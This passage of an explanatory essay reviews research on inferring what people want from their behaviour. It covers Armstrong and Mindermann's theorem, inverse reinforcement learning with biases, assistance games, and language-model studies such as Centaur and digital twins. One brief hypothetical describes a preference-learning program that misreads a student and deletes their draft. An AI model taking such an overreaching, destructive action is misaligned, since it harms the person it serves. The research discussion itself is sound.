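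One measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the viewer's behaviour is a million bits long. Running it produces the viewer's policy. A programmer could then add an instruction meaning "ignore all rewards and follow this policy", which would take perhaps a hundred bits. An explanation in which the viewer wants nothing therefore needs at most about 1,000,100 bits. Similar additions produce explanations in which the viewer is always rational or always does the worst thing. Whatever the shortest explanation is, these three are never much longer.

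The same method shows that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length, which combines the opposite reward function with a planner that reverses rewards before acting on them. If the sensible explanation is that the viewer wants sleep but gives in when tired, the counterpart says that they want to avoid sleep.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which such additions are short. They need a condition like this because which program is shorter depends on the language, as with plus and quus. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones would qualify.

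They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that human biases are full of detail. In a well-known experiment, asking people to think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to cover how strong this effect is in every situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people's judgements of what is rational depend on culture, on the individual and even on the order of the questions, so the sensible explanation must contain information that isn't in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour, without success.

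Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that similar constructions still work. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude explanations in which one of them is trivial, but it would still allow mixtures that use one such explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

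### The comparison with physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events with laws that act on initial conditions, and this approach also allows degenerate explanations. The universe might have begun as an empty void, with a single law stating that exactly the events we observe would then happen. Or the initial conditions might contain the universe's whole history, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one, yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

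Kokotajlo mainly argued that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour might itself be the shortest. A program that prints a billion digits of pi can be very short because it calculates them. A program that "just prints these digits" also needs the digits, and the shortest way to supply them is to include the calculation. Similarly, if the shortest way to generate the viewer's behaviour is to combine a wish for sleep with a weakness when tired, the program that ignores rewards will have to contain both. It will be a little longer than the sensible explanation, so the razor will rule it out.

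On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the behaviour it explains, not just that human biases are complicated, because human behaviour is very complicated too. Kokotajlo added that physicists have not found a complete theory either, but nobody takes this as evidence that simplicity is a bad guide.

Armstrong conceded that the proofs about degenerate explanations are much stronger than the case for the conjecture. But one of his two main replies was that the reversed twin remains a problem even if Kokotajlo is right. If the sensible explanation is very short, so is its twin, and a helper that acted on the twin would do the opposite of what the viewer wants. Kokotajlo answered that any scientific theory has a twin with two minus signs that cancel out, and that scientists have no trouble ignoring it.

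Armstrong's other reply was about biases. The sensible explanation lets someone calculate how far the viewer's behaviour falls short of what they want in each situation. These facts are complicated, and the degenerate explanations contain nothing like them. On two of them the viewer never falls short, and on the reversed one they always do, by the same amount. A program that produces both the behaviour and the facts about bias should therefore be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless there is a simple way to calculate the biases from the behaviour. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, since Kokotajlo's hypothesis is that the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the biases. Armstrong agreed this was possible but thought it unlikely, because nobody has found a simple way to extract them.

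Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved. Nobody can settle it by calculation, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. This doesn't affect the theorem that any want fits any behaviour, which doesn't involve simplicity.

The comparison with physics is weaker for the reversed twin. A physicist can ignore a pair of cancelling minus signs because both versions of the theory predict the same events, and physicists usually need only the predictions. Both versions of the viewer would also have the same late nights, but a helper would do opposite things for them.

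Veedrac, the commenter who compared preferences to temperature, pointed out that any slight advantage the razor gives the sensible version for having fewer minus signs depends on how we describe the system. Suppose one chess program looks for the move with the highest score, while in another all the scores are negative and the program looks for the lowest. If the second program runs on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, the same wires may be active in both machines. The difference between trying to win and failing to lose would then lie in our description, so a helper can't tell from the length of a program whether a high number is good for the person.

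The weak assumption that people do what is good for them more often than what is bad for them is enough to rule out the reversed twin. Biases are harder to identify, because no single assumption separates every lapse from every odd but genuine taste. Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate explanations, but that others almost as bad would take their place. Excluding all of those would amount to describing the sensible explanation by hand.

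Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity is not enough. He expected a mature science of the mind to describe many interacting parts that do not divide neatly into wants and a planner. People would then have to debate which parts a helper should respect and which it should correct. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion. They say that a normative assumption is also needed, meaning an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. They add that people must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's aims.

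### Predicting an agent whose circumstances change

Real observers see what someone does in only some situations, not in all of them as in Christiano's table, and have to guess the rest. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate the limits of such guesses for AI agents. They generously assume that the agent always chooses what it believes will work best, that its beliefs about its present surroundings are correct, and that the observer can see both its choices and how well they turn out. But the observer can't see the agent's internal model of what causes what.

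In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure may be in state 0 or state 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure in state 1. The AI might have either of two internal models, A and B. In the table, 1 means that the treatment works and 0 that it doesn't:

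| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results, A and B (treatment 0 / 1) | With the drug, model A (0 / 1) | With the drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions for every patient, and an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. No amount of data from ordinary patients could show which model the AI has. With the drug, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but one with model B would switch to treatment 0. The models' predictions can differ because patients of types 2, 3 and 5 normally have blood pressure in state 0, so the data don't show how these patients respond in state 1.

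Before seeing any data, an observer would know only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lay between −100 and +100 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues show that data from the ordinary cases narrow this range to between −40 and +80. The range still includes both positive and negative numbers, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI considers better.

They could do so if the drug changed less. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 with the drug is

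P₁ − P₀ − (1 − s)

where s is the share of patients whose blood pressure is normally in state 1, and P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all patients who are in that state and recover under treatments 1 and 0. In the example, this is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Suppose instead that 90% of patients were already in state 1, and that P₁ was 0.7 and P₀ was 0.4. The lowest possible advantage would then be 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. Behaviour is thus a good guide to changed circumstances when most of the record already comes from circumstances like them.

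Watching the AI in several settings narrows the range further. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI intends to be fair, in the sense of expecting that its decisions would have served a person equally well if that person had belonged to another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing this.

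These results concern AI agents, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so it also applies to people to the extent that they act on beliefs about what causes what. Some of the assumptions are much less plausible for people, because people make mistakes and are often wrong about their surroundings, and an observer can rarely measure directly how well things have turned out by their standards. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that pursues a private goal instead of the one the observer can measure. Unless the observer assumes some connection between the two goals, the agent's observed behaviour doesn't rule out anything it might do when circumstances change. If the observer can assume that the agent counts at least 90% of the measured successes as successes, the range narrows again, but only to between −64 and +82 points.

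Suppose two late-night viewers both watch until one and get up at seven. One believes they would only lie awake if they went to bed earlier, and the other believes they can manage on six hours' sleep. If both take jobs that start at six, the second may begin going to bed earlier, while the first sees no point in trying. A service that had recorded all their late nights before the change could not tell which viewer held which belief.

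## What has to be added to behaviour before wants can be inferred

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any want can fit any behaviour, so an observer trying to work out what someone wants has to assume something about how that person makes mistakes. The observer can also ask the person, but then has to assume something about the answers.

### Two explanations of the same late nights

Suppose the late-night viewer watches another video on 90% of nights and goes to bed on the rest. If their choices are noisy but unbiased, as inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes, the difference in value between watching and sleeping is

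ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

so the viewer wants to watch.

But many people give less weight to benefits that come later. The viewer enjoys a video at once and a good night's sleep only the next morning. Suppose that at the moment of choice they count the later benefit at half its value. If a video is worth 7.2 to them and sleep is worth 10, they compare 7.2 with 5. The difference is again 2.2, so they again watch on 90% of nights, but in this case they want sleep more.

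The halving comes from hyperbolic discounting, a model that in its simplest form multiplies the value of anything d steps in the future by 1/(1 + d). It explains why someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

It also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If each step is eight hours, a viewer who decides at seven in the morning whether the app should lock at eleven that night is two steps from the video and three from the good morning. The discounting viewer therefore compares 7.2/3 with 10/4.

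| | Watches, if deciding at 11 p.m. | Watches, if deciding at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy but unbiased | 90% (difference of 2.2) | 90% (difference of 2.2) |
| Discounts later benefits | 90% (7.2 against 5) | 48% (2.4 against 2.5) |

An observer who offered the choice at both times could tell which model fits. They would still need a normative assumption to call the impatience at night a mistake, because the viewer's wants might change over the day.

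### Inferring the bias together with the want

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience at the same time. It starts with many possible people who differ in what they value, what they believe, how much they discount the future and how randomly they choose. It then gives more weight to those who would have been more likely to act as the observed person did.

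In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating a doughnut instead. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer to where she started. The program infers that she either chose very randomly or failed to foresee that she would give in. In the second case, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, but not by enough for her to walk past the shop.

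Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts, perhaps because she knows they would tempt her. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed.

In a third example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips and takes Beth's roundabout route to the café on another. The program gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation, whereas counting visits would suggest that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

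That is barely a majority, and the reported margin of error was seven points. There is also no fact about what an invented character wants, so the experiment could show only that the program reasons roughly as people do. On Armstrong's view of preferences, this would count as success. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning how people err

Evans and colleagues had to choose which biases their program would consider, and nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

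They tested this on simulated agents moving through random mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, while others were short-sighted, impatient, or over- or underconfident about risks. Half of the agents also chose with random errors. For each method, the researchers calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the wants that the method had inferred:

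| What the method assumes | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent always chooses the best action | 67% |
| The agent is noisy but unbiased | 80% |
| Learned planner, assumed to be close to rational | 86% |
| Learned planner, with some of the agent's wants already known | 90% |
| Learned planner, with neither of these assumptions | 3% |

When the agent was rational, the method that scored 3% predicted 72% of the agent's actions in new mazes, against 64% for the version that assumed near-rationality. It had found a planner and a set of wants that together matched the behaviour, but the wants were almost useless to anyone trying to help the agent. This is direct evidence that a model can get better at predicting behaviour while failing to capture the goals behind it.

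The results for learned planners were less encouraging than they look in the table. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, and it introduced errors. A program that calculated exact plans recovered 98% of the reward from the rational agent, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But it recovered only 9% from an agent that differed only in making random errors, because it wrongly assumed the agent made none. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases. They also warned that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

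### When mistakes are informative

An observer who knows how someone errs can sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can pursue either of two rewards, but risks falling into a hole if they do. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows their preference.

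Random errors can help for a similar reason. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. If this viewer's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to nothing over time, an observer can do well at identifying their favourite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. But the observer can't in general learn how the viewer ranks everything else, because someone who always watches thrillers might hate comedies or like them just as much.

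The observer can do better if the viewer keeps choosing noisily even after learning how much they enjoy each genre. Suppose the viewer settles into watching thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and horror 9%. By the noisy-choice formula, a thriller is worth about 1 unit more to them than a comedy, and a comedy about 1 unit more than a horror film. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer using these frequencies will get ever closer to the viewer's full set of relative values, as the viewer's early experiments become a shrinking share of the record.

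This was not tested on people. The observer also has to know how noisy the viewer's choices are, and the viewer must eventually estimate their own enjoyment accurately. Someone who underestimates every night how tired they will be the next day may never learn to estimate it accurately.

### When the assumed model is wrong

An observer's model of choice is misspecified when it doesn't match how people really choose. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans gave everyday examples. A person walks to a café that has closed, and a program that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. Another person keeps forgetting their passwords, and the program infers that they intend to keep resetting them. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects.

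Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person who cared about the task would do it on the first day, because in this example waiting only reduces the reward. After six days of data on her relaxing, a program that modelled her choices as noisy but unbiased assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the program treated her behaviour as noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

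A program can also misread what people want if it accounts for the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that accounted only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

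Such errors may barely affect the accuracy of predictions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that accounts for the goal could be right every day, but a few small mistakes would make it less accurate than the first.

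A defender of prediction can answer that people who work towards a goal do the work differently from people who enjoy it, and that a detailed enough record would show this. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but note that the language models that best predicted text had largely ignored grammatical structure, even though linguists expected it to help. The record may also leave out the goal itself. For example, someone's browsing log could contain months of course notes but not the exam they were studying for or the internship it led to.

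If every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, it matters how wrong a model can be before its conclusions fail. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person's actual policy may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function becomes faulty.

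The viewer's late nights show why the type of departure matters. If an observer misjudges only how random the viewer's choices are, the estimated difference of 2.2 will be too large or too small, but watching will still come out ahead. Misjudging how much the viewer discounts the future can reverse the ranking. Keep the value of sleep at 10, and let the viewer count later benefits at a fraction δ of their value. They will watch on 90% of nights if a video is worth

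10δ + 2.2

An observer who ignores discounting will conclude that the viewer prefers watching. This is correct if δ is above 0.78, because a video is then worth more than 10. If δ is lower, the observer infers the opposite of the viewer's real preference, even though the model still fits the 90% exactly.

### Letting the machine ask

The observers described so far only watch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues proposed assistance games, a framework in which the person and the machine can communicate. Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with the researcher Daniel Filan that the two players share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it by interacting with the person.

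In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that naively adopted the wants it inferred from someone's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it should have the coffee ready by the time the person has washed. The ordinary method also assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who knows a robot is learning may act in ways meant to teach it. Hadfield-Menell adds that the ordinary method gives people no way to describe their goals in words. If they try, the robot learns only how they would like it to talk.

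Asking is useful when a machine is uncertain about a person's goal. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a viewer wanting another video and wanting to go to bed, and people answer this question correctly nine times out of ten. Asking instead of guessing would raise the machine's chance of being right from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose the helper takes the viewer's log at face value and is therefore 90% sure that they want the video. Out of 100 such viewers, it expects 90 to want the video, nine of whom will say "bed" by mistake. It expects the other ten to want bed, and nine of those to say so. An answer of "bed" therefore leaves it with even odds, and it expects to be right 90% of the time whether it asks or not. A machine with a bad model of human error can be too confident to gain anything from asking.

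Hadfield-Menell regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. When interviewed, he thought that existing methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for very capable systems. He also pointed out that people can convey only limited information about what they want. The framework assumes that the person knows their goal, but the film viewer who is still trying out genres does not.

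### Why answers need interpreting too

An answer is also behaviour, and the viewer might say "I'd rather be asleep" only to reassure a worried friend. Asking therefore adds evidence of what the viewer wants to a log of late nights only when it is safe to assume that people's answers are usually sincere and informed.

Without some such addition, a longer record may not help at all. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, consider two possible worlds that would produce the same archive about a person, with the same probabilities, but in which the person prefers different actions. A procedure that uses only the archive must behave identically in both worlds. If it picks the action preferred in one world with probability q, it can pick the action preferred in the other with probability at most 1 − q. So in one of the worlds it is wrong at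 least half the time, however many records from the same source are added.

One example is a diarist who is deciding whether to join a church. The diarist's archive contains messages and descriptions of feelings, including enjoyment of a meal with two missionaries. Two possible worlds could contain this same archive but differ in a preference about commitment that the diarist has not yet expressed. Another account of the same dinner would not reveal that preference.

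Alpay and Alpay explain that reliable declarations of preference, interventions or justified limits on which worlds are possible could distinguish between wants that fit the same behaviour. For the late-night viewer, an observer could ask, offer the morning lock, or assume a particular kind of impatience. The result covers only worlds that produce exactly the same archive, and many wants probably do leave some trace in what people write and do. It shows that enough data will not always reveal a preference, but it does not rule out machines learning preferences.

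A machine that asks people what they want must also keep their statements separate from its own guesses. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small language model 32 invented cases, each containing an original record, such as an instruction from the owner. They asked two versions of a yes-or-no question about each case, and the model answered 45 of the 64 questions correctly. When they added five copies of an assistant's summary that contradicted the original record, the model got 32 right, no better than guessing, even though labels showed where every item came from. When they removed the summaries before the model could read them, it again got 45 right. Larger models might use the labels better.

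### Correcting the machine's guesses

A system can show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it, instead of asking them open questions. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in two experiments in *From Weights to Words*. Two films differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from a choice between them why someone made it. To address this, the researchers had a language model list possible reasons for choosing each of many options and condense these into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth and intensity of action.

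Participants then made twenty choices each. In one experiment, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose between films. About a third of the participants only made choices. The rest also saw three guesses about their preferences after each choice. Some of them could keep or delete each guess, while others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

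The researchers measured how well each model predicted choices that they had held back:

| What they added | Gain for dilemmas (percentage points) | Gain for films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named qualities, compared with random combinations of features | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or deleting guesses, on top of the named qualities | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adjusting guesses, on top of the named qualities | +2.3 | +2.6 |

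The largest gains came from an assumption, drawn from a language model, about which qualities are likely to matter to people. These gains required no feedback from participants. Feedback usually improved the results further, and it helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

Participants preferred the summaries that used their feedback in every comparison, even where keeping or deleting guesses about films had not improved the predictions. They may have liked a summary because they had helped to write it, or because it captured tastes that their twenty choices didn't reveal. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measured accuracy only against further choices. In the dilemmas, participants said which action was "more ethical or understandable", a moral judgement that may differ from what they would want to do.

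A system can also decide which questions are worth asking. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The person keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. A standard learner might infer that the mug's distance from people doesn't matter. The paper's robot instead looks for signs in the demonstrations that the teacher neglected some aspect of the task. It discards what it had inferred about that aspect, then asks the teacher to choose between movements that differ in it.

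In simulations, this method recovered the intended reward 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Its largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a subsequent study with twelve people, both the targeted questions and explanations of what to pay attention to significantly improved the results. But the researchers had told the participants which four objectives to pursue, and had given the robot the aspect that the demonstrations neglected. The study therefore shows that good questions can help a robot recover an assigned goal, which is easier than discovering what people want for themselves.

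Directing people's attention also had a drawback. When only one aspect needed clarifying, the simulated robots that told people to focus on it did better at first but then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that aspect against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named aspect over everything else.

### What people may be unable to put into words

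Even someone who answers sincerely may leave out part of what they want because they can't describe it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories and decisions to accept academic papers or merge computer code. For each of 42 tasks, they trained one model directly on the texts and the judgements. They gave another model only each text's scores on explicit criteria, which a language model or a simple program had assigned.

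For votes on short stories posted to Reddit, the model with explicit criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, and the fully trained model did so 79.2% of the time. Since guessing would achieve 50%, the criteria captured

(66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) ≈ 57%

of what the fully trained model could predict. By field, the figure was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. When the two models disagreed about which of several papers would be cited more, the fully trained one was right more than four times as often.

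Spangher and colleagues tested whether missing criteria, badly worded criteria or irrelevant cues such as text length explained the gap, and found that they did not. They do not go as far as claiming that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't state. Language models had also proposed the criteria, so the results do not directly show what the voters or reviewers could have said themselves.

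The judgements were also made by groups, and a story's popularity doesn't show what any particular reader wanted. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, so it could be smaller for one person's tastes. If individuals do have such a gap, a reader's sincere description of the stories they like would be incomplete. A machine would have to learn the rest from the reader's choices, and would again need assumptions about which were mistakes.

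## What language models recover about people's aims

A video service's log may show that a viewer was still watching at one in the morning. The next day, the viewer may tell a friend in a message that they had meant to stop at eleven, that they regret staying up, and that they will charge their phone in the kitchen tonight. People also write down the reasons for their decisions, complain about things they shouldn't have bought and correct anyone who misunderstands them. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous collections of such text, so it trains on many cases in which people point out their own mistakes. However, what people write is still behaviour and may be insincere.

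Training a model to predict text may reward it for working out what people want. Suppose a story mentions that a shopper has butter on his list but margarine in his basket, and that he looks down at the tub while queuing at the till. The model's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to whatever came next. If the shopper goes back to the fridge, the loss is 0.51 for a model that gave this a probability of 0.6 and 2.30 for one that gave it 0.1. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) that a model might become good at such predictions by inferring a person's goal and working out roughly what someone with that goal would do.

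A sceptic can answer that characters who notice a mistake usually correct it, so a model could make the same prediction after learning only how people write about shopping. If Dennett is right that an intention is a pattern in behaviour, the disagreement is about how far the model's pattern extends. A model that had learned only common phrases should do badly when the usual continuation doesn't suit what this shopper wants, while one that had inferred his aim should tell him apart from other shoppers and predict what he does in an unfamiliar shop. If it played his part by itself, it should also keep looking for the butter after the staff had moved it to another shelf.

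### Predicting choices in experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines and learn from their winnings which one pays best.

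The researchers tested Centaur on people and experiments that were not in its training data. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The scores are average losses, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
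| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to the choice a person made. The psychologists' models, with a loss of 0.56, gave it about 57%.

Critics soon found that Centaur could predict many choices without a description of the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, traced much of its advantage to patterns in the order of a person's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well, or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they left only the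 choices, it did better on two.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The false instruction to press J every time is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed a person who plainly was not following it, and Centaur's task was to predict that person. Centaur's performance with the instructions deleted is better evidence that it could predict choices without them. But its predictions were worse in all of these conditions than with the full transcript, so it had been making some use of the missing text.

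Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same experiments. They then replaced what participants had seen and won with generic placeholders, but left the choices in place. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and did worse than chance, so they cannot have been relying on past choices alone.

The same study shows that a test on familiar experiments can overstate a model's ability. Eight models of very different sizes had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on experiments like those in their training data. On eighteen new experiments, their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen models did better on the new experiments than Qwen3-14B, a general language model with no special training on experiments.

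Taking part in an experiment by itself is harder for a model than predicting a person's next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After fifty rounds the payout rates swap, and people usually notice and switch machines within a few rounds. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

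Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama, though the choices came from a standard model of learning and not from people. When each model made its own choices, Centaur adapted less well than Llama. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the first machine after that machine had stopped paying. Someone who wants to win would switch, so those runs suggest Centaur learned that people repeat their choices but not why they do.

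The evidence is mixed. In another slot-machine task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur won about as much as people did, with an average score of 54.1 against their 52.8. Namazova and colleagues later found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more on this task when it had more rounds left to play.

Centaur's simulated choices can also help researchers understand real ones. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use only Centaur's choices to develop theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. On ten experiments with people, the best resulting theory had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories. Theories that the same system developed from those ten experiments did only slightly better, at 0.018. The researchers think this worked partly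 because the task was close to Centaur's training data.

Other critics say that even perfect predictions would not explain how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this argument, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A helper might not need a theory of the mind, but it would need to know what people want, and Centaur offers only limited evidence about that. In many of these experiments, the researchers told participants what to aim for, so the data show how people try to win points but not what they would pursue if nobody had given them a goal.

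### Simulating one particular person

Surveys and interviews come closer to people's own aims. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and backgrounds, the simulations matched people's answers 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing.

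People do not always agree with themselves, either. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore reported a normalised accuracy of

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 85%

Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this measure. Much of the 85% therefore reflects what people with similar traits tend to say.

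In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) separately measured how well a simulation captures how a person differs from others. They built digital twins, which are simulations of specific real people, by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. People and their twins then took part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

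The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too.

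| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person, and by no significant amount over one given the demographic facts. They improved the correlation more, but it remained weak. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, using the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If both people's twins answer 3, each is off by one. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but their answers now correctly rank which person feels less in control.

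The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

A more recent test, in a revised version of Park and colleagues' study, was more successful. It used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and compared its simulations with the real person and with a generic simulation given no personal information. Simulations based on demographic facts matched the generic one 75% of the time and the person 61%. Simulations based on a person's interview and survey answers matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73%. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

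This is good evidence that a current model can recover some of what is distinctive about a person's attitudes. The answers to only about one question in ten appeared in the interviews, so the model was not simply looking them up. Answers to another four in ten could be inferred from what people said. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

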